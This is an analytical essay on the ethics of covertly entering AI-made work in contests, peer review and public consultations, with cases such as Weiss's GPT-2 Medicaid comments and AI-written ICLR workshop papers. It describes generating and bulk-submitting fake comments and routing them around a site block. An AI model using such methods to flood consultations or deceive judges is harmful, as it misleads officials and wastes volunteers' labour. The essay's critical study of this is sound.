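# Secretly Submitting AI Work to Contests, Journals and Exams: Ethics and Evidence

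## What a covert demonstration is

Since 2022 researchers, artists and companies have entered AI-made work in contests, exams and peer review without telling the people who judged it, and have announced the result afterwards. In 2023, for example, Shen Yang, a journalism professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, produced a science-fiction story, *The Land of Machine Memories*, in about three hours, using 66 rounds of prompts to an AI program that also supplied the illustrations and the pen name. He entered it in a contest, mainly for beginners, run by a science writers' association in Jiangsu province. Fu Changyi, the director of the association's science-fiction committee, had invited Shen to enter and did not tell the judges that AI had written the story. Fu called it "a bit like an experiment". Three of the six judges voted for the story, enough for a second prize, and only one realised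 that a machine had written it, according to China Daily's *Possible indicator of things to come* (2024).

In a covert demonstration, someone (the demonstrator) submits AI-made work to judges who do not know it is AI-made when they assess it. The demonstrator intends to reveal this later, to show what AI can do or what the institution misses. Judges are anyone who assesses the entries, whether peer reviewers, exam markers or jurors. Organisers are the people who run the contest, conference, journal or exam and can give permission on its behalf. In Jiangsu, an organiser knew the work was AI-made but the judges did not, and much of the ethical argument depends on that difference.

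The first part is a matter of degree. Shen's AI drafts ran to about 43,000 characters and the entry to about 6,000, and Locus' *AI-Generated Novel Wins Chinese Competition* (2024) mentions some human editing. The novelist Rie Kudan won Japan's Akutagawa Prize in 2024 with a book in which ChatGPT's output came to roughly one page in 143. Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature* lists this among the confirmed cases, but hardly anyone would call Kudan's novel AI-made. A workable test is whether the AI produced what the judges are scoring, which in a fiction contest is the prose.

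Testing an institution by fooling it is older than AI. In 1996 the physicist Alan Sokal got a deliberately nonsensical article published in a cultural-studies journal and then announced the hoax. AI images began winning art and photography prizes in 2022, when a picture made with the image generator Midjourney won a category at the Colorado State Fair. In 2023 the photographer Boris Eldagsen won a category of the Sony World Photography Awards with an AI-generated image and turned the prize down. Researchers at the University of Reading secretly submitted AI-written exam answers alongside students' scripts and described the test in a 2024 study.

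### Who knows what

These cases differ in how much the demonstrator disclosed before the judging, and to whom.

| Level of disclosure | Organisers | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| Fully covert test | Know nothing | Know nothing |
| Organiser-approved blind test | Agree beforehand | Know nothing |
| Forewarned blind test | Agree beforehand | Know that some entries are AI-made, but not which |
| Open submission | Know | Know which entry is AI-made |

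Eldagsen's picture is the best-known fully covert entry, and *The Land of Machine Memories* was a blind test approved by the organiser. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest forewarned test, in which three papers by The AI Scientist, a system that writes whole research papers, went to reviewers who knew that some submissions were AI-generated. Yana Vagner's story, which won Russia's Valentin Kataev prize in 2025, was an open submission. It begins with her prompt and the AI's response, which made the collaboration obvious to the judges.

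Real cases do not always fit a single row. A Chinese newspaper report, relayed in English by Language Log's *AI wins literary prize?* (2023), describes Fu as one of the Jiangsu judges and says he kept quiet to see what the others would make of the text. If Fu was among the six who voted, one voter was not blind to the text's origin.

A contest can also allow AI without telling the judges which entries used it. In *Creative writing and AI*, Sowon Park, the head judge, describes a 2024 student contest at the University of California, Santa Barbara that welcomed human, machine and hybrid work. Every entrant had to document the process in a separate file, but the judges read the pieces without knowing how they were made. This did not deceive the judges, because they had agreed to read the entries that way.

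### Demonstration and cheating

Until the reveal, a covert demonstrator acts just like a student who hands in a chatbot's essay and hopes to keep the mark. The only difference is that the demonstrator intends to disclose the AI's role later, and nobody else knows of that intention when the work is judged.

The 2026 Nikon Small World in Motion contest shows how little outsiders can tell. *Microscopic Universes Come Alive in Nikon's Small World in Motion Contest* (Andres, 2026) reports that the contest, for films taken through a microscope, drew more than 340 entries from 40 countries. Ning Xu, an optical engineer at Tsinghua University, won first prize with a video whose caption described cilia, the tiny hairs lining the airways, beating abnormally in a child with primary ciliary dyskinesia, a rare respiratory disease. Robert Hirst, who has diagnosed the disease for 20 years, said publicly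 that the footage was not real. According to TechSpot's *Nikon photography contest winner loses title* (2026), a biologist then noticed structures that "pop in and out of existence", and a doctoral student reported what looked like an AI generator's watermark in the source image.

Xu replied that AI was used only in post-processing, to pick out features in a greyscale recording, and had not generated the cilia or their movement. Khedkar (2026), in *Nikon Disqualifies Winning Video Over AI Use After Weeks of Controversy*, reported for The Scientist that Nikon at first agreed that this was enhancement and within the rules. Nikon then relabelled the video a rendition and opened a review. On 8 October a group of clinicians and microscopists asked people to sign an open letter. Writing for the group, Pleasantine Mill (2026) pointed out in *Please sign and share* that the rules barred AI-generated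 videos and let Nikon request the original recording, which nobody outside had yet seen. Nikon disqualified the video the next day.

Nobody has presented Xu's entry as a covert demonstration. Xu said that the rules allowed what he had done, and he never said that he planned to reveal anything. Nikon's ruling does not establish that he cheated, because Nikon stated that it concerned only the video's eligibility and did not judge the entrant's "intent". An entrant can also misread the rules in good faith, which is how Xu described his own position, according to *Nikon disqualifies scientific photography contest winner over generative AI use* (2026). That account does not explain the oddities in the footage, but it is not an absurd reading of the rules, since Nikon had read them the same way a few weeks earlier.

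Suppose another winner, caught in the same way, says that the entry was a test of the judges and that they had planned to announce this the following week. A real demonstrator would say this, but so would a cheat who needed an excuse. The claim is easy to make once the secret is out, so it is weak evidence that the entry was a demonstration.

Better evidence has to date from before the exposure, and preferably from before the judging. A demonstrator can lodge a dated statement with a third party or agree terms with the organisers. But someone who deposits a sealed letter and can choose when to open it may reveal it only after winning or getting caught, and otherwise stay silent. A statement that commits its writer to announce the entry by a fixed date, win or lose, is much harder to abuse. It also puts failures on record, when otherwise only the demonstrator would know how many attempts there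 were.

Disclosing AI use before being caught is also some evidence that an entry was a demonstration. Eldagsen refused the Sony award himself, and told Orato in *Award-winning photographer Boris Eldagsen refused the Sony World Photography Award* (2024) that AI images should not compete with photographs in such contests. Refusing an award gives up a real benefit, but it can't show what the entrant intended when entering. People may decide to disclose only after winning, or drop an earlier plan to do so.

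Organisers mostly judge the entry rather than the motive behind it. Li (2026), in *AI entries stripped of contest prizes as organizers improve screening*, reports that two Chinese contests, one for calligraphy and one for photography, withdrew prizes in July 2026 after online viewers spotted signs of AI and the organisers concluded that the work was AI-generated. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences, requires authors to disclose AI use in a section of the paper. Under ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers*, this includes AI help in proposing hypotheses, designing experiments and interpreting results. A covert AI-made paper therefore breaks the conference's rules as soon as it is submitted, even if its authors plan to disclose the AI use later. Whether such a breach is also morally wrong is a separate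 question.

### Ability or vigilance

Some demonstrators want to test the AI's ability by seeing whether its work would pass if people judged it like everyone else's. Others want to test the institution's vigilance, meaning whether its judges notice what they ought to notice. Eldagsen belongs to the second group, since, according to The Young Reporter, his stated aim was to make award organisers more aware of the difference between AI images and photographs and to have them set up separate competitions.

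A single result can bear on both the AI's ability and the judges' vigilance, and people who report one tend to conflate the two. The Jiangsu votes show why they need separating. Wang Yanzhong, a novelist on the panel, did not realise at first that the story was AI-made and thought it outstanding next to the work of beginners. His reaction is evidence that the AI wrote well and that the panel was not vigilant. Another judge, Suo Hefu, found the story disjointed and weak as literature, but still gave it 72 when some human entries got 27. If a judge had recognised the story as AI-made and voted for it anyway, that would have been evidence of both the AI's ability and the panel's vigilance. A judge who failed to recognise it and voted it down for dull prose would have provided evidence of neither.

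The contest's selectivity also matters. About 90 of the nearly 200 Jiangsu entries won something, and 18 shared the second prize. Winning a prize when so many entries do is weak evidence of ability. It may still be decent evidence about the judges' vigilance, because judges can fail to spot AI work in an easy contest as well as in a hard one.

People can also learn how vigilant a contest is without a covert demonstration. Nikon's panel gave first prize to a video that Hirst says he immediately recognised as fabricated. Nobody set that up as a test, but the award is evidence about the contest's checking, and would be even if Xu's account of his intentions were entirely true.

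### How the judging works

In peer review, other researchers in the field assess a research paper before a journal or conference accepts it. The ICLR chairs say its main purpose is to separate signal from noise, since no one can read everything. They also want it to improve the work, show non-experts what is credible, and help institutions decide on jobs and grants. Reviewers ask whether convincing evidence supports the paper's claims, and whether the finding is new and important. The chairs regard correctness as mostly objective, though often laborious to check, and importance as a matter of the community's taste.

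Organisers may reject a paper for breaking a formal rule before any reviewer reads it, which is called a desk rejection. ICLR can desk-reject a paper if its main text exceeds the page limit or if it reveals its authors' names. *The AI Review Lottery* (2024) describes the procedure for the remaining papers. Reviewers bid for the papers they would like to review, and an algorithm assigns them. Each paper typically gets three or more reviews with scores from 1 to 10, where 5 and 6 are around the acceptance threshold. The authors respond to the reviewers, an area chair weighs the reviews and recommends a decision, and more senior chairs make the final decision. For the 2027 conference, the process takes nearly three months, from 16 September to 9 December 2026.

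Conferences also host workshops, which are smaller meetings on a single theme with their own reviewers and an easier standard. Yamada and colleagues report that the main conference at ICLR 2025 accepted 32% of submissions, while the workshop that received The AI Scientist's papers accepted 70%. So "an AI passed peer review at a top conference" can mean that the main conference accepted its paper or that a less selective workshop did.

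Blind marking means that assessors do not know whose work they are assessing. In exams, the marker sees a candidate number instead of a name. At ICLR, which is double-blind, reviewers and authors do not see each other's names. Anonymity is meant to keep reputation and friendship out of the score, but it also makes covert entries easy, because reviewers who may not ask who wrote a paper can't easily ask whether a person wrote it. ICLR names the authors at the end and publishes every submission, including rejected and withdrawn ones, so a demonstrator's failed attempts remain visible there, whereas a contest that announces only its winners leaves no public record of them.

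An ethics board is a committee that reviews research on people before it starts. In the United States it is usually called an institutional review board, or IRB. The board weighs the risks to participants against the value of the study and asks whether they have consented. If the researchers plan to deceive participants, it also asks whether the study could work without the deception. The judges are the participants in a covert demonstration, so university researchers generally need a board's approval to run one. An artist who enters a photography contest normally does not.

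When a board allows deception, it usually requires a debriefing, in which the researchers tell participants afterwards what they did and why. A good debriefing happens soon, reaches each participant directly and lets them ask questions or complain. The public announcement that completes a covert demonstration need not meet any of these conditions, and a judge may learn of the deception from the news.

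## The case that secret submission is a fair test

Demonstrators who have deceived an institution tend to defend themselves with four arguments. They say that people behave differently when they know they are being tested, and that institutions have little reason to look for their own failures. They also say that the public has an interest in hearing about those failures, and that work should be judged on its content, whoever or whatever produced it. One can accept any of these arguments and reject the others, and they don't all justify the same amount of secrecy.

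### Four arguments for secrecy

The argument from realism is that secret submission shows how reviewers normally behave. A reviewer who expects AI-made papers looks for signs of a machine as well as the usual weak evidence and trivial findings, and may reject a good paper for sounding odd or pass a bad one for sounding human. Andrea Colamedici, an Italian philosopher who published a book written with AI under an invented author's name, made a similar argument to La Nación (2025). He said he had not wanted merely to describe in theory how narratives spread, and thought it necessary to create "a practical demonstration".

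To be realistic, a test has to be secret only from the people whose behaviour is being tested. If those people are the judges, the organisers can know everything and the judges will still read the entry as they would any other. The organisers also have to be unaware when the test covers their own checks, such as whether a photography contest asks winners for the original file. Even then, one senior person could often approve the test and tell nobody else.

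One argument for secret submission is that organisers have little incentive to run such a test themselves. If they discover that the judges rewarded a machine, they have to explain this to the other entrants and perhaps run the judging again, but if they never look, they face no consequences until an outsider finds out. Max Weiss, a Harvard undergraduate who tested a US government website in 2019, describes an example in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* (2019). In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission asked the public about repealing net neutrality, the requirement that internet providers treat all websites alike. It received 22 million comments, about 96% of them produced by simple search-and-replace programs. At least ten were submitted under the name "Elvis Presley". Two federal bodies already recommended cheap defences such as CAPTCHAs, the small puzzles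 that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Two years later the government's Medicaid consultation page still did not use them.

This is good evidence that a public scandal may not be enough to make institutions fix a known weakness, but weaker evidence that they refuse to look into it. In October 2019, two days before Weiss began his test, a Senate subcommittee published an investigation into abuses of public comments at more than a dozen agencies.

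Weiss defended his test mainly on public interest grounds, calling it "a public interest demonstration" and writing that "democracy is not improved by silence and avoidance". He also opposed criminal penalties for automated comments. He argued that real manipulators run almost no risk of getting caught, so the law would mostly deter the researchers who expose them. How much the public interest can justify depends on who relies on the institution. A consultation can affect whether people keep their health insurance, and doctors act on what medical journals publish. The argument is weaker for a beginners' fiction contest, because very few people would be worse off for not knowing that its judges can't recognize a chatbot's writing.

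When Intology announced that the ACL conference had accepted a paper by its AI research agent, Zochi, it wrote that "intellectual contributions should be judged by their substance rather than their source". On this view, withholding the source does the judges no harm, because knowing it should not have changed their verdict. But if the source is irrelevant, nobody has to reveal it afterwards either, and a cheat could use the same defence as someone demonstrating what AI can do.

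The argument for secret submission also works much better for some kinds of work than for others. A mathematical proof is valid or invalid regardless of who found it. But one of the comments that Weiss's program sent to the government was written as if by a social worker with 35 years' experience helping families in Idaho, and a reader would give it weight only because they believed the social worker existed. Experimental papers fall in between, because reviewers can check the reasoning but mostly have to trust that someone ran the experiments as described. Intology seems to accept part of this, since it said that its researchers had verified Zochi's results and code before submission and remained responsible for the paper as its authors.

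### Weiss's Medicaid comments

US federal agencies must invite public comments on many of their decisions and consider the relevant comments. In October 2019 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) invited comments on Idaho's plan to add work-reporting requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The comments carried legal weight. Weiss points out that courts had already blocked similar plans in three other states, partly because officials had failed to consider objections.

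Weiss took the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and trained it further on 18,896 comments from earlier Medicaid consultations, with Idaho's place names swapped in. The model produced 179,034 new comments. Weiss read 2,082 of them and picked out 1,001 that were coherent and relevant. Between 26 and 30 October, a program on his laptop submitted them all, pausing for random intervals. They made up 55.3% of the 1,810 comments CMS received. He put the cost at under $100.

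The site stopped accepting connections from Weiss's computer after 897 comments, so the program sent the remaining 104 through servers in Seattle and Frankfurt. Weiss had planned for this because he wanted to find out whether a block would stop the comments.

He then hired people online to tell the machine's comments from the others. The 108 who passed a screening test with obvious examples were right 49.6% of the time, about what chance would produce. They recognised only 31% of the machine's comments and mistook a third of the others for machine-written. These last mistakes fit the realism argument that suspicious readers start to see machines behind typos and capital letters. But Weiss did not test a comparison group of unwarned readers, so the survey can't show how much difference the warning made.

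The survey also weakens the case for his secrecy. Weiss's best-known finding, that people could not tell machine-written comments from human ones, came from readers who knew that some were machine-written. The secret submission showed only that the website would accept automated comments in bulk. It did not measure whether CMS staff would have noticed them, since Weiss withdrew the comments as soon as the consultation closed. His survey readers are a poor substitute for those staff because they spent an average of 13.5 seconds on each comment. They also saw only comments that a human had filtered for quality, although Weiss argued that software could do the filtering too.

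His safeguards were unusually thorough. He capped the number of comments to avoid overwhelming the consultation, and ended each with one of ten short tags so that CMS could identify it. On 4 November, the first working day after the consultation closed, he told CMS what he had done, withdrew all 1,001 comments and sent lists separating them from the rest. He said CMS was understanding and supported removing them. He also kept the submission script private.

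Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor, said in the Harvard Gazette's *How I hacked the government (it was easier than you may think)* (2020) that several groups within the federal government were "actively making changes" because of Weiss's work. Sweeney was not a neutral source, because she was editor-in-chief of Technology Science, the journal that published the study and that lists submitting and then withdrawing fake comments among the studies worth doing. Febrizio (2023), writing for George Washington University's centre for regulatory studies after ChatGPT's release, was less worried about the weakness itself and thought that existing safeguards made the chatbot unlikely to cause new problems for public comments.

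The safeguards had two gaps. Nextgov's *How AI-powered bots could drive the conversation on pending federal regs* (2019) reported that Weiss withdrew the comments once they passed half of the total. By Weiss's dates, they stayed on the public record for days while the consultation was still open, so real commenters could have read them and responded to people who did not exist, which withdrawal could not undo. Weiss also had a stake in the outcome. He had spent the previous summer campaigning to defend and expand Medicaid, and more of his fake comments opposed Idaho's plan than supported it. That slant came from the earlier comments in the training data rather than from any choice of his, and nothing suggests that he meant to influence the decision. But until 4 November, CMS was relying only on his good faith, without knowing it.

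### *Ipnocrazia*

Colamedici's book had fewer safeguards and a much larger audience. *Ipnocrazia* ("Hypnocracy") is an essay on how people in power manipulate the public's sense of reality. It reached Italian bookshops on 15 January 2025, according to El Cronista. Its named author was Jianwei Xun, supposedly a young philosopher from Hong Kong living in Berlin. Tlon, which Colamedici had co-founded, published it. He appeared in the book only as its translator, and his note praised the text as "something rare".

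The first printing was 70 numbered copies, but the book had three reprints within a month. Le Figaro interviewed Xun. The journal Le Grand Continent printed an essay under Xun's name. In February a speaker at a round table in Cannes presented the idea of hypnocracy, and El País covered it the following month.

Sabina Minardi, editor-in-chief of the Italian magazine L'Espresso, revealed on 4 April 2025 that the author was invented. According to El Austral de Osorno's *Descubren que el autor del libro del año, 'Hipnocracia', no existe* (2025), she had doubts about the writing and had repeatedly tried to interview the author. Le Grand Continent's *Vivons-nous à l'ère de l'hypnocratie ?* (2025) gives the same date for its own disclosure, an interview in which "Xun" explained that he was a collaboration between Colamedici and two AI systems, Claude and ChatGPT. *Hypnocracy* (2025), from Colamedici's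 own publishing house, Tlon, credits L'Espresso with the discovery.

Colamedici did not choose when to confess, and La Nación describes him as cornered when he told Minardi. It is hard to say whether he would have come forward without her. In his favour, a stunt in which an invented author writes about manufactured reality makes most sense if readers eventually find out. That evidence is circumstantial, though, and he apparently had not publicly committed to a date for telling them. He told the New York Times, in *A.I. Can Trick You, Warns Book That Hid A.I.'s Help Writing It* (2025), that the book was a performance meant to show the dangers of "cognitive apathy", the mental laziness that could set in if people let machines think for them. Jonathan Zittrain (2025), who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, called it "performance art, or simply marketing, that involved using a pen name".

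*Ipnocrazia* is a weak test of AI. Colamedici said that he developed ideas from his earlier books and used the two AI systems mainly to attack those ideas, and that Xun was not an AI-generated philosopher. The episode does show that several editors and journalists did not check whether an author existed, a mistake they might well have made even if Colamedici had written every word himself.

The reactions also raise the question of whether the source of a work matters. Limón (2025), in *Jianwei Xun, the supposed philosopher behind the hypnocracy theory, does not exist*, quotes Emilio Carelli, the director of L'Espresso, who asked whether AI's part in the book really mattered if its theses were correct or had started a serious debate. El País took down its article, evidently because it thought that AI's part did matter. Limón also reports that the lack of a label broke the EU's AI Act, but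 this looks wrong, because the Act's labelling duties did not yet apply in early 2025. Colamedici said that the theses lose nothing from the disclosure. Yet Tlon says that the book demonstrated, among other things, "the ease with which a fictitious identity can acquire authority". If that is right, readers gave the book credit because of who they thought had written it, which suggests that its source did matter to them.

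### The comparison with red-teaming

Defenders of covert demonstrations often compare them to red-teaming, in which someone attacks a system to find its weaknesses. The comparison is attractive because red-teamers also deceive people and need surprise. For example, companies routinely send their own staff fake scam emails to see who clicks.

An authorised penetration test, the standard form of red-teaming for computer systems, usually starts with the owner's written permission, without which the same actions could be a crime. The owner and testers then agree on which systems the testers may attack, when, and by what methods. They set limits on harm, such as leaving customers' data alone, and name someone who can stop the test. Afterwards the testers report privately to the owner, who gets time to fix the problems before anyone publishes them.

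Government undercover tests are a closer match, because the agency under test doesn't have to agree. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, applied by phone and online for subsidised health insurance on behalf of 12 invented people. Eleven got it. The applications went through HealthCare.gov, which CMS runs, so CMS had already been tested covertly when Weiss tested it in 2019. But GAO acts under powers that Congress gave it and has to answer to Congress for how it uses them. It also normally lets an agency comment on its findings before publishing them.

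| Condition | Authorised penetration test | GAO undercover test | Weiss's comments | *Ipnocrazia* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | From the system's owner | From Congress, not the tested agency | None | None |
| Scope | Agreed with the owner | Set by GAO, which answers to Congress | Set by Weiss alone | No known limit |
| Limits on harm | Agreed beforehand | Set by GAO | Cap, tags and full withdrawal | None known |
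| Private report before publication | Yes | Normally | Yes, about six weeks before | No, a journalist exposed it |

By definition, a fully covert test has neither the organisers' permission nor a scope agreed with them. A demonstrator can set limits alone, as Weiss did, but then nobody else can object that they are too loose. Weiss decided alone to send the last 104 comments around a block. He may have been right that this was harmless, but a penetration tester would clear that kind of step with the owner first.

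The other two conditions are largely within the demonstrator's control. A demonstrator can withdraw a winning entry before it displaces someone else's, although the judges won't get back the time they spent on it, and can tell the organisers privately before telling the press. The need for realism doesn't justify skipping the private report, because by then the judging is over.

Independent security research is a better comparison for defenders to use than the commissioned penetration test. Independent researchers often look for flaws in products without asking the maker, and the profession largely accepts this if they avoid harm and report what they find. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge such good-faith research under the main federal hacking law. Weiss fits the comparison fairly well, since he mostly tested a website. A secret contest entry fits less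 well, because the demonstrator has to use the real jury while it is judging real entrants, whereas a security researcher can often work on a separate copy of the software.

The fake scam emails are sent with the management's knowledge but without the staff's, which makes them equivalent to a blind test that the organisers have approved. The comparison with red-teaming therefore mostly supports deceiving judges when the organisers have agreed to it.

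### If the organisers would refuse

Defenders reply that a rule requiring permission lets an institution decide whether anyone may test it. The worst-run contests and journals have the most to hide, so they are the most likely to refuse. If only the confident ones agree, the published results will make institutions in general look better than they are. Asking would also ruin some tests, because the people who would give permission are the ones being tested. Alan Sokal, for example, was testing whether the editors of a cultural-studies journal would print nonsense.

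The risk that organisers will refuse permission is real, but smaller than defenders of secret submission suggest, because some organisers have agreed. Fu Changyi invited the AI-written story into the Jiangsu contest himself. The leadership of ICLR 2025 co-operated fully with researchers who wanted to submit papers by The AI Scientist to one of its workshops, according to the Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist*, and the University of British Columbia's ethics board approved the study. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* explains that the researchers had also committed to withdrawing any accepted paper before publication. Two cases don't show that most organisers would agree, but they are reason enough for a demonstrator not to assume a refusal.

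A submitter who is refused permission may also be able to ask a higher authority. GAO's tests work because someone above the agency can authorise them, and many institutions have similar oversight. A workshop answers to its conference, a journal to its publisher, and a federal agency to an inspector general. These bodies could approve a test without telling the people being tested. Where no such body exists, as with a small independent contest, the case for submitting without permission is stronger, but the public usually has less at stake in the result.

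The reply therefore justifies a fully covert test only in a fairly narrow set of cases, where the institution matters to the public, nobody with authority over it will approve a test, and no open method would answer the question. Even then, the demonstrator would still have to limit harm and report privately to the institution. Weiss did both, and his test involved an institution that matters to the public, but he told CMS only afterwards and describes no earlier attempt to get anyone's approval. Colamedici told La Nación that he had thought for a long time about whether the project was legitimate, but he still made that decision on everyone else's behalf.

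## The case that it wrongs the judges and the other entrants

Weiss sent his fake comments to an agency whose paid staff had to read them. Most peer reviewers are volunteers, and in March 2025 several academics objected when two start-ups used reviewers to test AI systems without asking them.

### The ICLR workshop dispute

At the start of that month Autoscience announced that ICLR 2025 workshops had accepted papers by Carl, its AI research system. Carl proposes hypotheses, writes and runs the code for experiments, and drafts the paper. Staff tell it at certain points whether to continue, and they fix the citations. The reviewers accepted three of Carl's four papers without knowing that it was an AI system, according to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026).

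Intology followed with two workshop papers by Zochi. One of them, *Compositional Subspace Representation Fine-tuning for Adaptive Large Language Models* (Zhou, 2025), has a single human author. In the acknowledgements, Zhou credits Zochi with the hypothesis, experiments and writing, and adds that people checked the results, made the final edits and drew the diagram. This disclosure is frank, but authors normally leave acknowledgements out of the anonymous version that reviewers read.

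Kyle Wiggers reported the objections in TechCrunch's *Academics accuse AI startups of co-opting peer review for publicity* (2025). An ICLR spokesperson confirmed to TechCrunch that neither company had told the conference beforehand about its AI-made papers, whereas Sakana AI had. Prithviraj Ammanabrolu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, complained that companies were using peer reviewers to evaluate their systems, although nobody had agreed to do that work for free. Ashwinee Panda, a researcher at the University of Maryland who was organising one of the workshops, thought it disrespectful of reviewers' time to submit AI-made papers without giving organisers a chance to refuse. Sakana had given Panda that chance, and Panda had refused. Alexander Doria, co-founder of the AI company Pleias, wanted a regulated company or public agency to charge for evaluating AI-made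 papers and to pay the researchers who did the work.

Autoscience had withdrawn its papers by 3 March, more than two weeks before TechCrunch's article. AI News (2025) reported that the company wanted to avoid controversy while conferences worked out their rules, and that it planned to propose a workshop for research by autonomous systems. Autoscience also said that sound results belong in the public record whoever or whatever produced them, and that people should be able to tell AI-made work from human work. Labelling the work would satisfy both principles, but Autoscience had not labelled its papers for the reviewers.

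According to a forum post, *AI-authored papers*, Intology agreed that AI should not be credited as an author and said it was discussing with the workshop organisers whether and how to present the results. When it later announced Zochi's ACL paper, Intology said it had submitted only one paper to avoid overwhelming the reviewers, and that its own staff had answered them. This reduced the burden on reviewers, but the announcement mentions no prior agreement with ACL. Autoscience announced another ICLR workshop acceptance in April.

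### What the reviewers agreed to

People who volunteer to review for a workshop agree to help a research community choose and improve its papers. Intology and Autoscience also used the reviewers' work to show how good their products were. Eliot Cowan, Autoscience's chief executive, told Buntz (2025), in *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically peer-reviewed paper*, that peer review "builds credibility for the automated research scientists we're building". Intology's ACL announcement included a sign-up form for Zochi.

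The companies could reply that everyone does this. Academics need publications to get jobs, and large technology firms have used conference papers as advertising for years without paying the reviewers. I think the companies would be right that others share their motive, but this doesn't answer the complaint.

Reviewers of a Google paper are judging the paper, as they believe they are. Intology's main claim, however, was that reviewers had approved a machine's work, and those reviewers did not know they were supplying the evidence for it.

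A better reply is that reviewers at a double-blind conference have arguably already agreed not to care who wrote a paper. But anonymity normally hides which researcher did the work, and a reviewer can still assume that some researcher did. The organisers can see the names and can act on problems that the reviewers can't see. At the ICLR workshops, the names would not have helped the organisers, because Zhou's paper had a human name on it.

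Panda's refusal shows that the companies could not assume consent. Other organisers said yes to Sakana, so reasonable people in the same position can give different answers, and the only way to find out is to ask. The complaint about consent does not depend on whether reviewers also count legally as research subjects.

Still, this was a fairly small wrong. The reviewers did a task they had signed up for, on a topic they knew, and nobody exposed or ridiculed them by name. Many would probably have overlooked the deception if it had done them no other harm, but much of the anger was about the time they had lost.

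### Unpaid labour

Intology reported five reviews for its two papers. At two to four hours each, they took 10 to 20 hours of unpaid expert work.

That range may be low. In a survey by SciPinion, a company that polls scientists, 41% of respondents typically spent two to four hours on a review and 53% spent longer, including 7% who spent more than 16 hours. *Inside The Unjournal* (Reinstein, 2025) reports that evaluators for The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, take a median of eight hours. At that rate, Intology's five reviews would have taken 40 hours. But workshop papers are short, and reviewers probably spend less time on them than on journal articles, so two to four hours is a reasonable guess. It doesn't include the organisers' time.

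One company's 10 to 20 hours barely burden a field, but the total grows in proportion to the number of demonstrators. The table shows the total if each one submits two papers and receives five reviews, as Intology did. It compares those reviews with the 75,800 that ICLR 2026 received, according to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI* (2025).

| Demonstrators | Reviews | Hours of reviewing | Compared with ICLR 2026's reviews |
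|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10–20 | 0.007% |
| 10 | 50 | 100–200 | 0.07% |
| 100 | 500 | 1,000–2,000 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000–20,000 | 6.6% |

A hundred people running tests they intend to reveal would use up roughly six months to a year of one person's full-time work. It would take about a thousand to make a visible difference to a conference of ICLR's size, and there is no sign of that many.

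The number of papers per demonstrator could grow much faster. Jeff Clune, one of the researchers behind The AI Scientist, estimated that it produced a paper in 15 hours for about $140, according to Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready*. ICLR 2026 had about four reviews per submission, so a paper sent there would take 8 to 16 hours of reviewers' time. A hundred such papers would cost the demonstrator $14,000 and take reviewers 800 to 1,600 hours. Cowan told Buntz that Autoscience sometimes produces more papers than its staff can read, and that it hopes to run hundreds of thousands of automated researchers. He did not say it would submit everything they write. But if 100,000 of them each sent one paper a year to a conference like ICLR, the papers would need about 400,000 reviews, more than five times as many as ICLR 2026 received.

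Defenders can fairly answer that each sound AI-made paper takes no more time to review than a sound human one of the same length, and perhaps less than the bad human papers reviewers often read. But the effort of writing has always limited how many papers people submit. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist quoted by Scientific American, thinks a graduate student might need a whole semester to write a first accepted workshop paper. When writing takes 15 hours of computer time, that limit disappears, and reviewers' time becomes the scarce resource.

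Human authors, unlike AI systems, also add to the pool of potential reviewers. *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Khuong, Guyon and colleagues, 2025) reports that NeurIPS, another of the main machine-learning conferences, had 21,575 valid submissions to its main track in 2025 and 20,518 reviewers. A conference like that can cope with more papers much better if the number of researchers available to review them also grows.

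An obvious remedy is for the company to make up for the labour it used. *Towards A Sustainable Future for Peer Review in Software Engineering* (2026) proposes requiring anyone who submits a paper to review for the same venue, as ACL already does. Intology could have reviewed five papers for the workshops that reviewed its two. It could also have paid for the reviewers' work, as Doria proposed. At an illustrative $100 an hour, 20 hours would have cost $2,000. Either would address most of the complaint about labour, but not the complaint about consent, because the company would still have taken the reviewers' time without asking.

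Doria's paid panel would solve both problems, but it would be somewhat less realistic because its members would know they were evaluating AI. Mixing in human-written papers would help. The panel could then say whether the AI's work was good, but not whether ordinary volunteers would have noticed its faults.

Another reply is that reviewers can't complain, because some of them use AI too. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, screened all the ICLR 2026 reviews and classed 21% of them, about 15,900, as fully AI-generated. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (2026) warns of a loop in which AI systems review papers that other AI systems wrote. If the Pangram figure is right, it lowers any estimate of the hours people spend reviewing, since a chatbot's review doesn't take anyone four hours. But it doesn't justify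 using the time of the reviewers who did the work themselves, and a demonstrator can't choose which kind of reviewer to get.

### Places lost to other entrants

An AI-made entry takes another entrant's place only if the number of places is limited. If a workshop has room for 40 posters and one of the 40 chosen is AI-made, the paper ranked 41st is rejected because of it. A workshop that accepts every paper above a certain standard would not reject anyone else's paper to make room.

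The harm to other entrants was probably slight at the ICLR workshops. Workshops like these accept most submissions, so a paper that just missed out would have been among the weaker ones, and its authors could have tried another workshop. The stakes are higher at a main conference. NeurIPS accepted 24.52% of submissions in 2025, so good papers miss out, and one acceptance can affect a doctoral student's job application. Intology kept its place at ACL, which by Intology's account had accepted only 21.3% of papers the year before.

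Autoscience's withdrawal kept Carl's papers out of the workshops, but it would have helped a rejected author only if the organisers still had time to offer the place to someone else. A demonstrator who cares about this can withdraw as soon as the reviews arrive, before the organisers make their decisions, and will by then have learned most or all of what the test was meant to show.

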